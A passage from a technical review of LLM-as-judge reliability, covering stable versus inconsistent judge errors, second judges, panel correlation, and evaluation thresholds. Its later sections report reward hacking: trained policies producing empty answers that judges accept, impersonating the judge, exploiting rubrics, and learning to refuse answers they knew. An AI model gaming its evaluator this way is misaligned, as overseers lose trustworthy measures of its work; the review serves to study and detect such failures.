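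GPT-6 Astra's small overall loss of accuracy also hides a weakness in chat. Misleading style raises its error rate there from 13.2% to 22.6%, but has almost no effect in code and mathematics. When a strong judge can check an answer, it does so and ignores the presentation, but in chat there is often less to check.

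## Can a second judge catch the stable errors?

If a judge gives the same wrong verdict every time, asking it again won't reveal the error, but a different judge may disagree with it. To catch these errors, the second judge has to be right on the items that the first consistently gets wrong, however accurate it is on other items.

Suppose the second judge repeats a stable error with probability *r*. Comparing the two judges then exposes a share 1 − *r* of the stable errors. If the first judge's own flips already reveal a share *h* of all its errors, the two checks together reveal

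*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*).

For example, if swapping reveals 30% of the errors and the second judge repeats 40% of the rest, the two checks together reveal 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72% of the errors. If the second judge repeats all of the rest, the total stays at 30%.

With more than two possible verdicts, the second judge may be wrong in a different way, which exposes the error without correcting it.

### GPT-6 Astra as a check on JEV

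In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra was right on 60 of the 75 JudgeBench pairs that JEV got wrong in the original order. Swapping the answers flagged only 23 of those 75 errors, and JEV got the other 52 pairs wrong in both orders. Both judges were wrong on only 15 pairs, so GPT-6 Astra must have corrected at least 37 of the 52 stable errors (71%).

The result looks even better after a human reviewed the labels. Based on the reviewer's counts, GPT-6 Astra was right on 55 or 56 of the 60 JEV errors whose labels the reviewer confirmed. On most of the 15 errors that both judges made, the reviewer found no clear winner or disagreed with the label.

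JEV is a much weaker check on GPT-6 Astra than GPT-6 Astra is on JEV. It matched the label on only 9 of GPT-6 Astra's 24 errors. Across all 69 pairs on which the two disagreed, the reviewer sided with GPT-6 Astra on 57 and with JEV on one, and found no clear winner on 11.

Disagreement is harder to use on RewardBench, where the two judges are about equally accurate. With JEV's probabilities averaged over both orders, GPT-6 Astra was right on 54 pairs that JEV missed, and JEV was right on 60 that GPT-6 Astra missed. Disagreements therefore included about half of JEV's errors but gave almost no indication of which judge was wrong.

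### How many judges is a panel worth?

A common measure of overlap is the correlation between two judges' errors, like the one between two runs of the same judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured it for ten judges, built from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation was 0.206 on 1,133 pairs from RewardBench 2.

They convert this into an effective number of independent judges. For *n* judges with average error correlation ρ, it is

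*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Ten judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.206 are equivalent to 10 / 2.85, or about 3.5, independent judges. If the correlation stays the same as the panel grows, this number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 4.9.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, but their average error correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help, since the correlation was about the same between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40).

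The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07, which seems to make them ideal partners. But correlation is symmetric, and usefulness as a check is not. If the first judge has error rate *e*₁ and the second has *e*₂, the chance that the second repeats one of the first's errors is

*r* = *e*₂ + ρ√(*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)(1 − *e*₁)/*e*₁).

The next table applies this to the average error rates that Hossain and colleagues report on the 400 pairs, 11% for six leading models and 34% for the five open-weight models with the pairwise prompt. The table's figures are rough estimates for an average pair of judges, and they cover all errors, not just stable ones.

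| First judge | Second judge | Error correlation | First judge's errors exposed | Its correct verdicts flagged | First judge wrong when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Leading | 0.07 | 86% | 9% | 82% |
| Open-weight | Open-weight | 0.20 | 53% | 27% | 50% |
| Leading | Leading | 0.44 | 50% | 6% | 50% |
| Leading | Open-weight | 0.07 | 57% | 33% | 18% |

The first and last rows have the same correlation, but a leading model is a good check on a weak one, while most of a weak model's disagreements with a leading one are false alarms. When the first judge is a leading model, disagreement predicts its errors with an AUROC of about 0.72 if the second judge is another leading model and 0.62 if it is an open-weight one, even though the two leading models' errors are much more correlated. A weak judge's errors can be independent of a strong judge's just because the weak judge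 makes so many that the strong one avoids.

Hossain and colleagues point out that the effective number of independent judges doesn't predict accuracy either. Eleven judges of both kinds were equivalent to 3.8 independent judges and reached 91.5% accuracy by majority vote. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were equivalent to only 1.4 and reached 93.3%.

### JEV's most confident errors

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied the errors that a judge makes with high confidence. They gave JEV and three cheaper reasoning models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) 5,003 judgments to make on nine human-labeled datasets. In each judgment, the judge decided how well one text met one rubric criterion. Seven of the datasets mostly use ordered levels, such as 1 to 5 for an essay's grammar.

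Rao and Callison-Burch took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of those seven sets, 84 in all. The three other judges repeated JEV's wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. The expected figure for independent errors was 50.3%. The researchers calculated it from how often each judge gave that same wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and label, so it already includes any general tendency to grade low.

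The table compares these with all of JEV's errors on the same material:

| Material | All errors repeated | Expected | Most confident errors repeated (of 36 verdicts) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 62.6% | 54.0% | 33 | 17.9 |
| Single chatbot turns (FED) | 59.7% | 37.4% | 35 | 15.3 |
| Whole chatbot conversations (FED) | 64.8% | 44.4% | 36 | 27.6 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 58.5% | 26.9% | 35 | 16.6 |
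| Answers to general questions (LFQA) | 67.5% | 33.3% | 36 | 18.5 |
| Chat replies based on a fact (USR) | 64.8% | 36.8% | 32 | 11.8 |
| Chat replies in character (USR) | 57.7% | 38.9% | 35 | 19.0 |

A second judge would disagree with about a third to two-fifths of all JEV's errors here, but with only 4% of the most confident ones. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't rerun JEV on this material, so they don't show directly that the 84 errors are stable. However, JEV almost never flipped its verdict at high confidence in the tests described earlier.

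Adding judges or using better ones caught few of the errors. The median verdict of the three models matched JEV's wrong answer on 82 of the 84 errors. At high reasoning effort, the models repeated 97.2% of the answers. When each model was replaced with a more expensive one from the same company, the new judges repeated 238 of 251 answers.

The same pattern appeared with the Decider, a similar model from Perplexity that, like JEV, returns probabilities without writing text. The same three judges repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, against 47.9% expected. The exception was the learners' essays, where they repeated slightly fewer errors than expected. All three were still wrong every time on those essays, and when their verdicts differed from the Decider's, most were even further below the label.

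These results conflict less than they seem to with GPT-6 Astra's success on JudgeBench, because only 9 of JEV's 75 errors there had a confidence of 0.9 or more. Most of the errors that GPT-6 Astra corrected were therefore ones where JEV's confidence was below 0.9. Across RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval, JEV gave a confidence of exactly 1 on 2,332 items and was wrong on about 51 of them. The two judges were both right or both wrong on all but two of these items, so GPT-6 Astra corrected at most two of those errors.

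Whether a second judge helps also depends on the task. Because GPT-6 Astra reasons, it can catch JEV's errors when the answer has to be worked out, as in the logic puzzles described earlier. It beat JEV by 21 points on JudgeBench's programming questions, but both judges were almost always right on RewardBench's code-repair pairs, where the bug is visible in the text. The judges in the rubric study also reasoned, but more reasoning can't determine how interesting a chat reply is.

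### When every judge misses the same label

If several different judges confidently give the same verdict and it disagrees with the label, the label may need checking. In LFQA, one answer claimed that LED televisions create images with light-emitting diodes, and another that an SD card needs no power supply. Both claims are false, but two of three raters called each answer "entirely accurate". JEV and the three other judges called both answers "partially accurate", and the three judges that wrote explanations identified the false claims.

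In other cases, the raters may have followed a convention that wasn't given to the judges. One criterion asks whether a chat reply makes good use of a supplied fact. In 18 items, the field for that fact contained only a marker that there was none. The raters marked the criterion as met on all 18, and JEV marked it as not met on 16. Gemini's stated reason was that the reply couldn't use a fact that nobody had provided. That is a sensible reading of the instructions, but it counts as an error because it disagrees with the raters.

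The essay grades may show a more ordinary version of the same problem. Trained raters graded essays by school students learning English, and may have judged "some errors in grammar" against what such learners usually write. The AI judges had only the wording of each level and a note that the top level meant "native-like facility". Raising every grade the AI judges gave by one level would make JEV and all three other judges more accurate on the essays, which suggests that they share a stricter standard than the raters.

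This explanation is plausible but untested, because Rao and Callison-Burch inferred the conventions from the judges' errors and didn't rerun the judges with clearer instructions. On the six sets with several raters per item, 62 of the 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed, so the label itself is debatable.

Disagreement among raters can't explain all of the shared errors. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, the physicians who supplied the labels were unanimous on 11 of 12 confident JEV errors, but the other three judges repeated JEV's answer in 32 of their 36 verdicts on those 12.

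*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern by comparing AI judges with individual people. Five AI judges and three human raters scored 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
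|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Made-up content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task requirements met | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the agreement between people. On the third, whose requirements a judge can verify, it was 88%. Mukherjee and colleagues found that averaging more judges brought the scores closer to the judges' shared standard, not to the human one. A second judge is therefore a better check on whether an answer meets a definite requirement than on whether people would like it.

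### Open answers leave more room to differ

Tan and colleagues seem to find the opposite for models answering questions. They looked at questions on which Qwen2.5 14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample, and Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of them.

Llama may also have been wrong on some of the other 90%, either by giving a different wrong answer or by giving Qwen's wrong answer on most runs but not all. The 9.6% is therefore a low estimate of how often a single answer from Llama would repeat Qwen's error.

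The number of possible answers also matters, as it does for reruns of one model. Suppose a second model is wrong on 40% of the questions that the first gets wrong. If there are two possible answers, it repeats the first model's error on all of that 40%, so comparing the models exposes 60% of the errors. If there are ten equally likely wrong answers, it repeats the error on only 4% of these questions, and the comparison exposes 96%. The second model is right on 60% of them in both cases, so the extra disagreements expose errors without supplying the right answer.

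Judges have few verdicts to choose from, even on a rubric with three to five levels, so the low overlap that Tan and colleagues found shouldn't carry over to verdicts. It may still apply to the reasoning behind them. If two judges each solve a mathematics problem before comparing the answers, they may make different mistakes and still choose the same wrong answer. Comparing their solutions could reveal an error that comparing their verdicts would miss.

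Tan and colleagues used the difference between models to build a better error detector. They gave the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and trained a probe on the verifier's internal activity, like the one they had used on the first model. They then combined the two scores:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × verifier's probe.

They chose λ, the weight on the verifier, using separate labelled examples. Adding the verifier raised AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.015 to 0.082 when the training and test questions came from the same set, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they came from different sets. Using different sets had weakened the first model's own probe.

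The gain seems to depend more on the verifier's size than on its family. For Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825:

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

The two large verifiers did almost equally well, even though one belongs to the same family as the model it was checking. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best weight was λ = 1, which gives the first model's probe no weight. Using a verifier from a different family helped a little, but most of the improvement came from using one that probably had more knowledge.

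## Does inconsistency still flag errors on outputs optimized against the judge?

Nearly all the items so far came from benchmarks whose authors chose the answers without regard to the judge being tested. *Optimized outputs* are answers that developers selected, or trained a model to produce, to get a high score from that judge. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it, so optimized outputs include some overrated answers along with good ones.

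### Picking the best of 100

Suppose a judge's score for a single answer is the sum of quality, bias and noise, as in the earlier model for pairs. The three are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 0.25 and 0.25, so the score has a standard deviation of 1.22. The highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or 3.07. Each part contributes in proportion to its variance: 2.05 from quality, 0.51 from bias and 0.51 from noise.

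If the judge scores the winner again, the new noise averages zero, so the expected score falls to 2.56. The rerun removes the 0.51 that came from noise, but every rerun still includes the 0.51 from bias. Averaging many runs before choosing gives a winner with higher expected quality, 2.24, but also higher expected bias, 0.56.

To see what this does to flips, give the judge a pass mark of 1, and count an error whenever it passes an answer whose quality is below 1:

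| | Any answer that passes | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality is below the mark | 44% | 6% |
| A rerun fails it | 32% | 2% |
| Share of the errors that a rerun flags | 52% | 15% |

In this example, selection makes a pass more trustworthy because the winner is usually good, but a rerun flags far fewer of the errors that remain. The winner's score is so far above the passing threshold that noise in the rerun rarely brings it below, even when the judge's bias inflated it.

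A normal distribution has few extreme values, so assuming one understates the danger from rare, large biases. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that adds 5 to its score on every run. The highest-scoring of 10,000 answers will almost certainly have the flaw, and its expected quality is about 1.2, compared with 3.1 if no answer had the flaw.

Real judges can have biases this large. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that answers with almost no content could win approval from many judges, even those given a reference answer. They first noticed this when a training run collapsed and the model stopped writing solutions. Majority voting did not reliably prevent these approvals, as we would expect if the judge repeats them.

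### What training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model called the *policy* writes several answers to each prompt, and the judge's scores determine which of them become more likely. Random noise in the scores is as likely to penalize a bad answer as to reward it, so its effects mostly cancel over thousands of updates, whereas bias pushes the same way every time. This suggests that the errors that grow during training are mostly stable ones, which the judge repeats when it scores the same answer again.

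Errors may pass through an unstable stage on the way. Suppose the judge accepts every wrong answer with the same probability, and training raises that probability:

| Chance of accepting a wrong answer | Two runs disagree | A rerun rejects an accepted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 5% |

As optimization against the judge continues, the flip rate on wrong answers rises and then falls, while the share of false acceptances that rerunning the judge would catch falls throughout. A developer who tracked only the flip rate could mistake its later fall for an improvement in the judge.

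Some developers might reward an answer only if it wins in both orders. This stops position bias from deciding the reward, but biases toward style or content usually remain when the order is swapped. Requiring two favorable verdicts can even strengthen the incentive to produce wrong answers that the judge consistently accepts. With a single verdict, a wrong answer that the judge always accepts gets twice the average reward of one it accepts half the time. If two independent runs must both accept the answer, it gets four times as much.

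### Wrong answers before and after training

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) comes closest to testing the prediction. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school math problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on those verdicts. Zhou made it answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, so its accuracy was only about 20%.

Training raised the judge's acceptance rate from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed flat. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed.

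Zhou also had four other judges score the same answers. The last column below is an upper limit on the flip rate, calculated from the acceptance rates rather than measured. A rerun would reverse the largest share of false acceptances if every wrong answer had the same chance of being accepted, and that share would be one minus the acceptance rate.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right minus wrong acceptance (points) | Most a rerun could expose |
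|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (trained against) | 65% → 91% | 31 → 6 | 35% → 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% → 83% | 36 → 10 | 42% → 17% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% → 77% | 38 → 17 | 43% → 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 27 → 8 | 52% → 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | 21 → 5 | 24% → 8% |

After training, rerunning the Qwen3 4B judge could catch at most 9% of its false acceptances, however much its verdicts varied. So a changed verdict on one rerun could distinguish the wrong answers it accepted from the right ones with an AUROC of at most 0.55.

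Disagreement between judges became more common but less informative after training. Before training, at least one of Llama and Gemma rejected 33% of the wrong answers that Qwen3 4B had accepted and 22% of the right ones. After training, those rates rose to 39% and 34%. The AUROC for using this disagreement to detect wrong answers among those Qwen3 4B had accepted fell from about 0.55 to 0.53. These figures come from the mildest of three training runs. Across all three runs, the judges unanimously accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training.

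Changing how the judge works had a much larger effect. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the solution, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers, much as GPT-4 copied Assistant B's miscount in the example at the start. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate, it accepted 1.2%. Whether the errors were stable therefore depended on how the instructions were reworded. Making the judge answer first works only if it can solve the problems, which this one did about 93% of the time.

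The more often the policy is wrong, the further a judge's acceptance rate can exceed the policy's accuracy. When Zhou let the policy reason, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap was only 9 points. Training produced no gap on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model answered well. These results therefore apply mainly to policies working on problems they usually get wrong.

### Does confidence survive?

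*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) also used labels, but measured a judge's confidence. Wang trained small Qwen2.5 policies on the same kind of mathematics problems. The reward came from the judge's relative probabilities of answering "Yes" and "No" when asked whether the solution was correct. For each pairing of policy and judge, Wang set a confidence threshold that 80% of the initial correct answers passed, and kept it fixed.

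The table shows how many of the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers fell below the threshold and so would have been caught. The AUROC is for each judge's confidence before training.

| Judge | AUROC at the start | Wrong answers caught at the start | Caught in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 55% | 1% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 57% | 1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 55% | 9% |
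| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 73% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 72% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 74% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 84% | 53% |

A better judge degraded less, but in every row confidence stopped flagging many of the errors. The policy's accuracy did not detectably improve under any of these judges, and under OLMo 2 1B it fell from 33% to 2%. Rewarding this small policy for correct answers produced no detectable gain either. A policy three times the size gained 5.4 points when rewarded for correct answers but did not improve when trained against a judge.

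Most of the accepted errors were ordinary wrong solutions. In one problem, Peter, Quincy and Randy draw 8, 28 and 5 pictures. The policy found all three numbers but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge scored the answer 0.82. Of 220 accepted answers that Wang examined, 127 had a wrong plan, 54 an arithmetic slip and 28 a misread quantity. In all but one pairing, the wrong answers the judge accepted were shorter than those it rejected, so a preference for longer answers is an unlikely cause.

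Wang took each score directly from the judge's probabilities, so rerunning the judge would show no sampling noise. Paraphrasing is the obvious remaining consistency test for these single answers, but the study doesn't include it.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in a run without debate. The judge's agreement with the truth fell steadily as the reward it gave rose and the policy's accuracy declined. Near the end of training, almost every output contained text impersonating the judge or the other debater.

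*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) also provides some evidence from a commercial setting, where a system repeatedly rewrote another model's instructions to raise a judge's pass rate. Adding the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, with no change in how precisely the model identified defects. Rerunning an unchanged test usually moved the total by no more than one case, so noise can't explain the increase. As before, individual verdicts could still have changed between reruns without moving the total.

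Training against a judge does not always end this way. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles with four versions of the judge's instructions. The model learned to exploit three of them but not the most explicit version, under which it improved about as much as a model trained with a formal checker. On simple integration problems, the model improved even though the judge was wrong about 10% of the time in each direction. A judge's mistakes do the most damage when the model can easily learn to trigger them.

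### Which errors does a policy find first?

Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested this directly in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on math problems, using seven judges that compared its answers with a reference. They tracked 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone symbol or a bare claim to be correct.

Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 test problems twice. An output counted as exploitation if it was one of the 14 kinds, the judge accepted it, and a rule-based checker marked it wrong. Lyu and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to the first of two consecutive tests in which the share of such outputs was at least 5 percentage points above its initial level both times.

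Before training, they estimated each pattern's *exposure*, the number of times per step that the policy would produce it and be rewarded:

exposure = answers per step × how often the policy writes the pattern × how often the judge accepts it.

In one run with 256 answers per step, the policy wrote one pattern 2.13% of the time and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems, for an exposure (expected accepted answers per step) of 3.3. The judge accepted another pattern on 90% of problems, but the policy wrote it only 0.59% of the time, for an exposure of 1.4. The policy exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first.

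The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the main runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. In the 24 runs with the four core judges, exposure predicted which patterns the policy would exploit with an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.937 for acceptance alone. In ten further runs, predictions based on exposure and recorded in advance were correct in nine.

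These patterns were too rare in the untouched policy for training to find them, so Lyu and colleagues added them to its earlier training data. The study therefore shows which available loophole a policy finds, but gives less evidence about how loopholes first appear.

The study can't show whether the judges were inconsistent on exploited outputs. Five of the seven judges always chose the most probable token, and the study doesn't report having any judge evaluate the same output more than once. A 61% acceptance rate means that the judge accepted the pattern on some problems and rejected it on others, but it might give the same verdict every time on any one problem.

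The order in which patterns took over does fit the prediction about training. In all six runs where the policy later began to exploit a second pattern, the judge accepted that pattern more often than the first. Early in training, a policy finds errors that it already tends to produce. If it also keeps producing errors that the judge accepts more reliably, those can take over.

### Repeatable errors need a pattern to spread

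Training can also teach a policy to exploit an error on one question without affecting its answers to others. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One artificial grader accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by an arbitrary calculation on the text. It made the same mistakes every time, but they had no pattern that a model could learn.

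After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions, which is the rate expected by chance. The model had memorized which individual wrong answers the grader would accept. By contrast, a grader bias toward long answers spread to new questions in all eight runs that tested it. Training therefore makes a grader's repeatable errors more frequent on the training prompts, but they spread to new prompts only if they follow a pattern the model can learn.

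Training against a judge can also make a policy stop giving right answers. With a strict acceptance threshold, one judge rejected eleven of Llama 3.1 8B's twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before, although none of those questions appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

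Checking verdicts for flips on the trained model's answers would miss this loss, because the model no longer gives the answers that the judge would wrongly reject. The judge gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the right capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected it because the threshold was above 0.98. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, as it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the policies lost 85–95% of the category.

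Consistency can still work as a reward if the model being trained can't influence it. Yue and Vance sampled a model's answers before training, then rewarded it during training for giving the most common answer and for abstaining where the samples disagreed. This did about as well on new questions as training with the correct answers. The samples were drawn before training, so the model couldn't change them by learning to sound more convincing.

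### Disagreement within an ensemble

Researchers have studied a related problem with reward models. A group of reward models, called an ensemble, might disagree about an answer that exploits only one of them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the models' scores: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average.

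A separate "gold" reward model stood in for true quality. Using the lowest score or the penalty to pick the best answer from a large pool did not lead to over-optimization, where a higher score starts to mean lower quality. Using the average did when 25% of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced over-optimization, but eliminating it also took a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

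The success of the disagreement penalty suggests that disagreement was higher on at least some of the overrated answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) describes less encouraging results from other studies. Gleave and Irving (2022) found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that some flaws fooled every member of an ensemble. Ensembles did better when their members differed before learning to score answers than when they differed only in that last stage of training.

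Afrin and Shihab show why shared errors limit the method. Suppose each of *J* judges makes an error *c* + *u*, where *c* is shared by all of them and *u* is its own. Then

variance of the average error = Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*,

expected disagreement = Var(*u*) × (*J* − 1)/*J*.

Disagreement depends only on *u*. For four judges, each with a total error variance of 0.25:

| Source of the error | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement |
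|---|---|---|
| All individual | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Half shared | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| All shared | 0.25 | 0 |

The ensemble is least accurate in the last row, where its members never disagree. No analysis of the scores alone can solve this problem, because an error shared by every judge looks the same as a difference in quality, as a single judge's taste did in Xu and colleagues' proof.

In a small test on mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each problem. At least one answer was right for 37% of the problems, but choosing by average score found a right answer for only 10%. Adding a penalty for disagreement among the models gave 11%, which is not a clear improvement. Averaging all five models was 2.8 points better than using one, and it reduced how much the winning answers were overrated.

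Judges can also share an error because they share instructions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical prompts using detailed rubrics. Frontier judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When judges from the same panel compared overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Applying the rubrics more consistently would not have exposed this conflict, though the verdicts made without rubrics are not ground truth either.

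### The missing experiment

No study found so far reports a judge's flip rate on a policy's outputs before and after optimization, along with correct labels. Zhou's acceptance rates limit what reruns could reveal, and Wang shows that confidence loses much of its value, but the prediction about flips remains untested.

The experiment would be fairly simple:

1. Train a policy against a fixed judge on questions with checkable answers, and save its outputs at several stages.
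2. Judge each output ten times with identical instructions, and once with each of several paraphrases that played no part in training.
3. If the judge compares pairs, set each output against a fixed answer and swap the order.
4. At each stage, report the error rate, the flagged share, and the AUROC of both flips and confidence.

A control policy trained on correct answers would show how much the flip rate changes simply because the outputs improve. A second control, a policy rewarded only for verdicts that stay the same after a swap, would show whether that rule encourages stable errors. Knowing the judge's biases in advance would also help. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a training environment that adds known biases to a judge, which could be used to check which of them each consistency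 test reveals.

Much of this experiment may not need new training, because Wang saved the policies' answers and plans to release the logs. Someone could then test the judges on those answers with new wording. If the outputs were independent, about 200 false acceptances at each stage would be enough to detect a fall in the flagged share from 30% to 10%. But outputs from one training run often repeat the same trick, so the experiment would need several runs.

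The number of errors matters as well as the share of them that the consistency test flags. If the judge's false acceptances doubled and the test still flagged 30% of them, the test would look as good as before but miss twice as many errors.

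## What should be done with flipped and with stable verdicts?

If only one of two answers is right, a flip proves that the judge was wrong once, but not which time. There are four main options for a flipped pair:

- Call it a tie, so that neither answer gains from its position.
- Average the judge's probabilities over both orders and take the more probable answer.
- Abstain, and leave the pair out of the results.
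- Pass it to a stronger judge or a person.

Averaging requires no extra calls to the judge, which has already seen both orders. But it can't help much if the judge can't identify the right answer. The accuracies that Li and colleagues report imply that averaging picked the right answer on about 56 of JEV's 95 flipped pairs, or 59%, not much better than chance.

Abstaining on flipped verdicts raises the accuracy of the remaining ones, partly because they are on easier items. If one chatbot is better than another only on hard questions, leaving out the flipped verdicts could hide the difference. Anyone who abstains should therefore report coverage (the share of verdicts accepted) along with accuracy.

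How much a stronger judge helps depends on its accuracy on these items. GPT-6 Astra was right on 90% of the RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval items combined, but on only 69.6% of those where JEV's confidence was below 0.6.

The best option depends on what the verdict is for. A leaderboard still works with some ties, and someone collecting training data can discard doubtful pairs. But if the verdict decides what happens to a single output, someone has to make a final decision.

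### Sending the least consistent items to people

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, used inconsistency to choose which items people should label. They had GPT-4 and ChatGPT each compare ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. With a standard prompt, swapping the order of the two answers changed GPT-4's verdict on 37 questions and ChatGPT's on 66.

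They then had each judge score the two answers six times, three in each order, explaining itself before each scoring. The average scores decided the winner. Each run also gave a verdict of win, tie or loss, and they measured the spread of the six verdicts by the entropy of the shares of wins, ties and losses. The entropy is 0 for six identical verdicts, 0.45 for a 5–1 split, 0.69 for a 3–3 split, and 1.10 for two of each verdict.

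Three of the paper's authors reviewed the 16 items with the highest entropy, and their majority verdict on each replaced the judge's. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors among the 16 | Errors among the other 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.5% | 73.8% | 9 (56%) | 21 (33%) |
| ChatGPT | 58.7% | 71.3% | 10 (63%) | 23 (36%) |

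Sixteen random items would have contained six or seven errors, so choosing by entropy found about three more. Wang and colleagues also found that, with ChatGPT as the judge, this method chose better items when the six verdicts were split between the two orders than when all six came from a single order.

The human check was always counted as correct in this experiment, because the same majority verdict also served as the label. Individual raters matched that verdict only 72% of the time on average, so a check by one person would have fixed fewer errors. About 70% of each judge's errors were among the 64 items that nobody checked.

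### How a threshold gets a guarantee

Checking the most doubtful fifth of the items fits a labeling budget, but it doesn't guarantee an error rate for the rest. Selective evaluation starts from an error rate the user can tolerate and accepts as many verdicts as possible without exceeding it. It uses a set of labeled items, called the calibration set, to choose the threshold for accepting a verdict.

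Jung and colleagues use a procedure called *fixed-sequence testing*. Suppose we want at most 10% of accepted verdicts to be wrong and we will tolerate a 10% chance of choosing a threshold that misses this target.

1. Run the judge on the calibration set, and record its confidence and whether each verdict matches the label.
2. Start with a strict threshold. Count the accepted verdicts, *n*, and the errors among them, *k*.
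3. Find the highest true error rate, *R*, at which *k* or fewer errors in *n* verdicts would still have a probability of at least 10%. This is the upper bound.
4. If the bound is 10% or less, lower the threshold a little and repeat. At the first failure, stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

If 12 of 200 accepted verdicts are wrong, the bound is about 8.8%, so we lower the threshold. If 27 of 300 are wrong at the lower threshold, the observed error rate is only 9%, but the bound is about 11.5%, so we return to the previous threshold. Testing in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure keeps us from trying many thresholds and picking one that passes by chance.

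The same method works for a chain of judges, each of which passes its doubtful items to the next. We calibrate each judge on the items that the earlier ones passed on, and divide the 10% chance of failure among the judges.

Jung and colleagues tested a chain of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo with 500 calibration labels, over 1,000 random splits of the data. On TL;DR summaries, where the target was 90% agreement with people, the chain accepted 55.7% of verdicts and met the target in 90.8% of splits. On Chatbot Arena, where the target was 85%, it accepted 63.2% of verdicts and met the target in 91.0% of splits.

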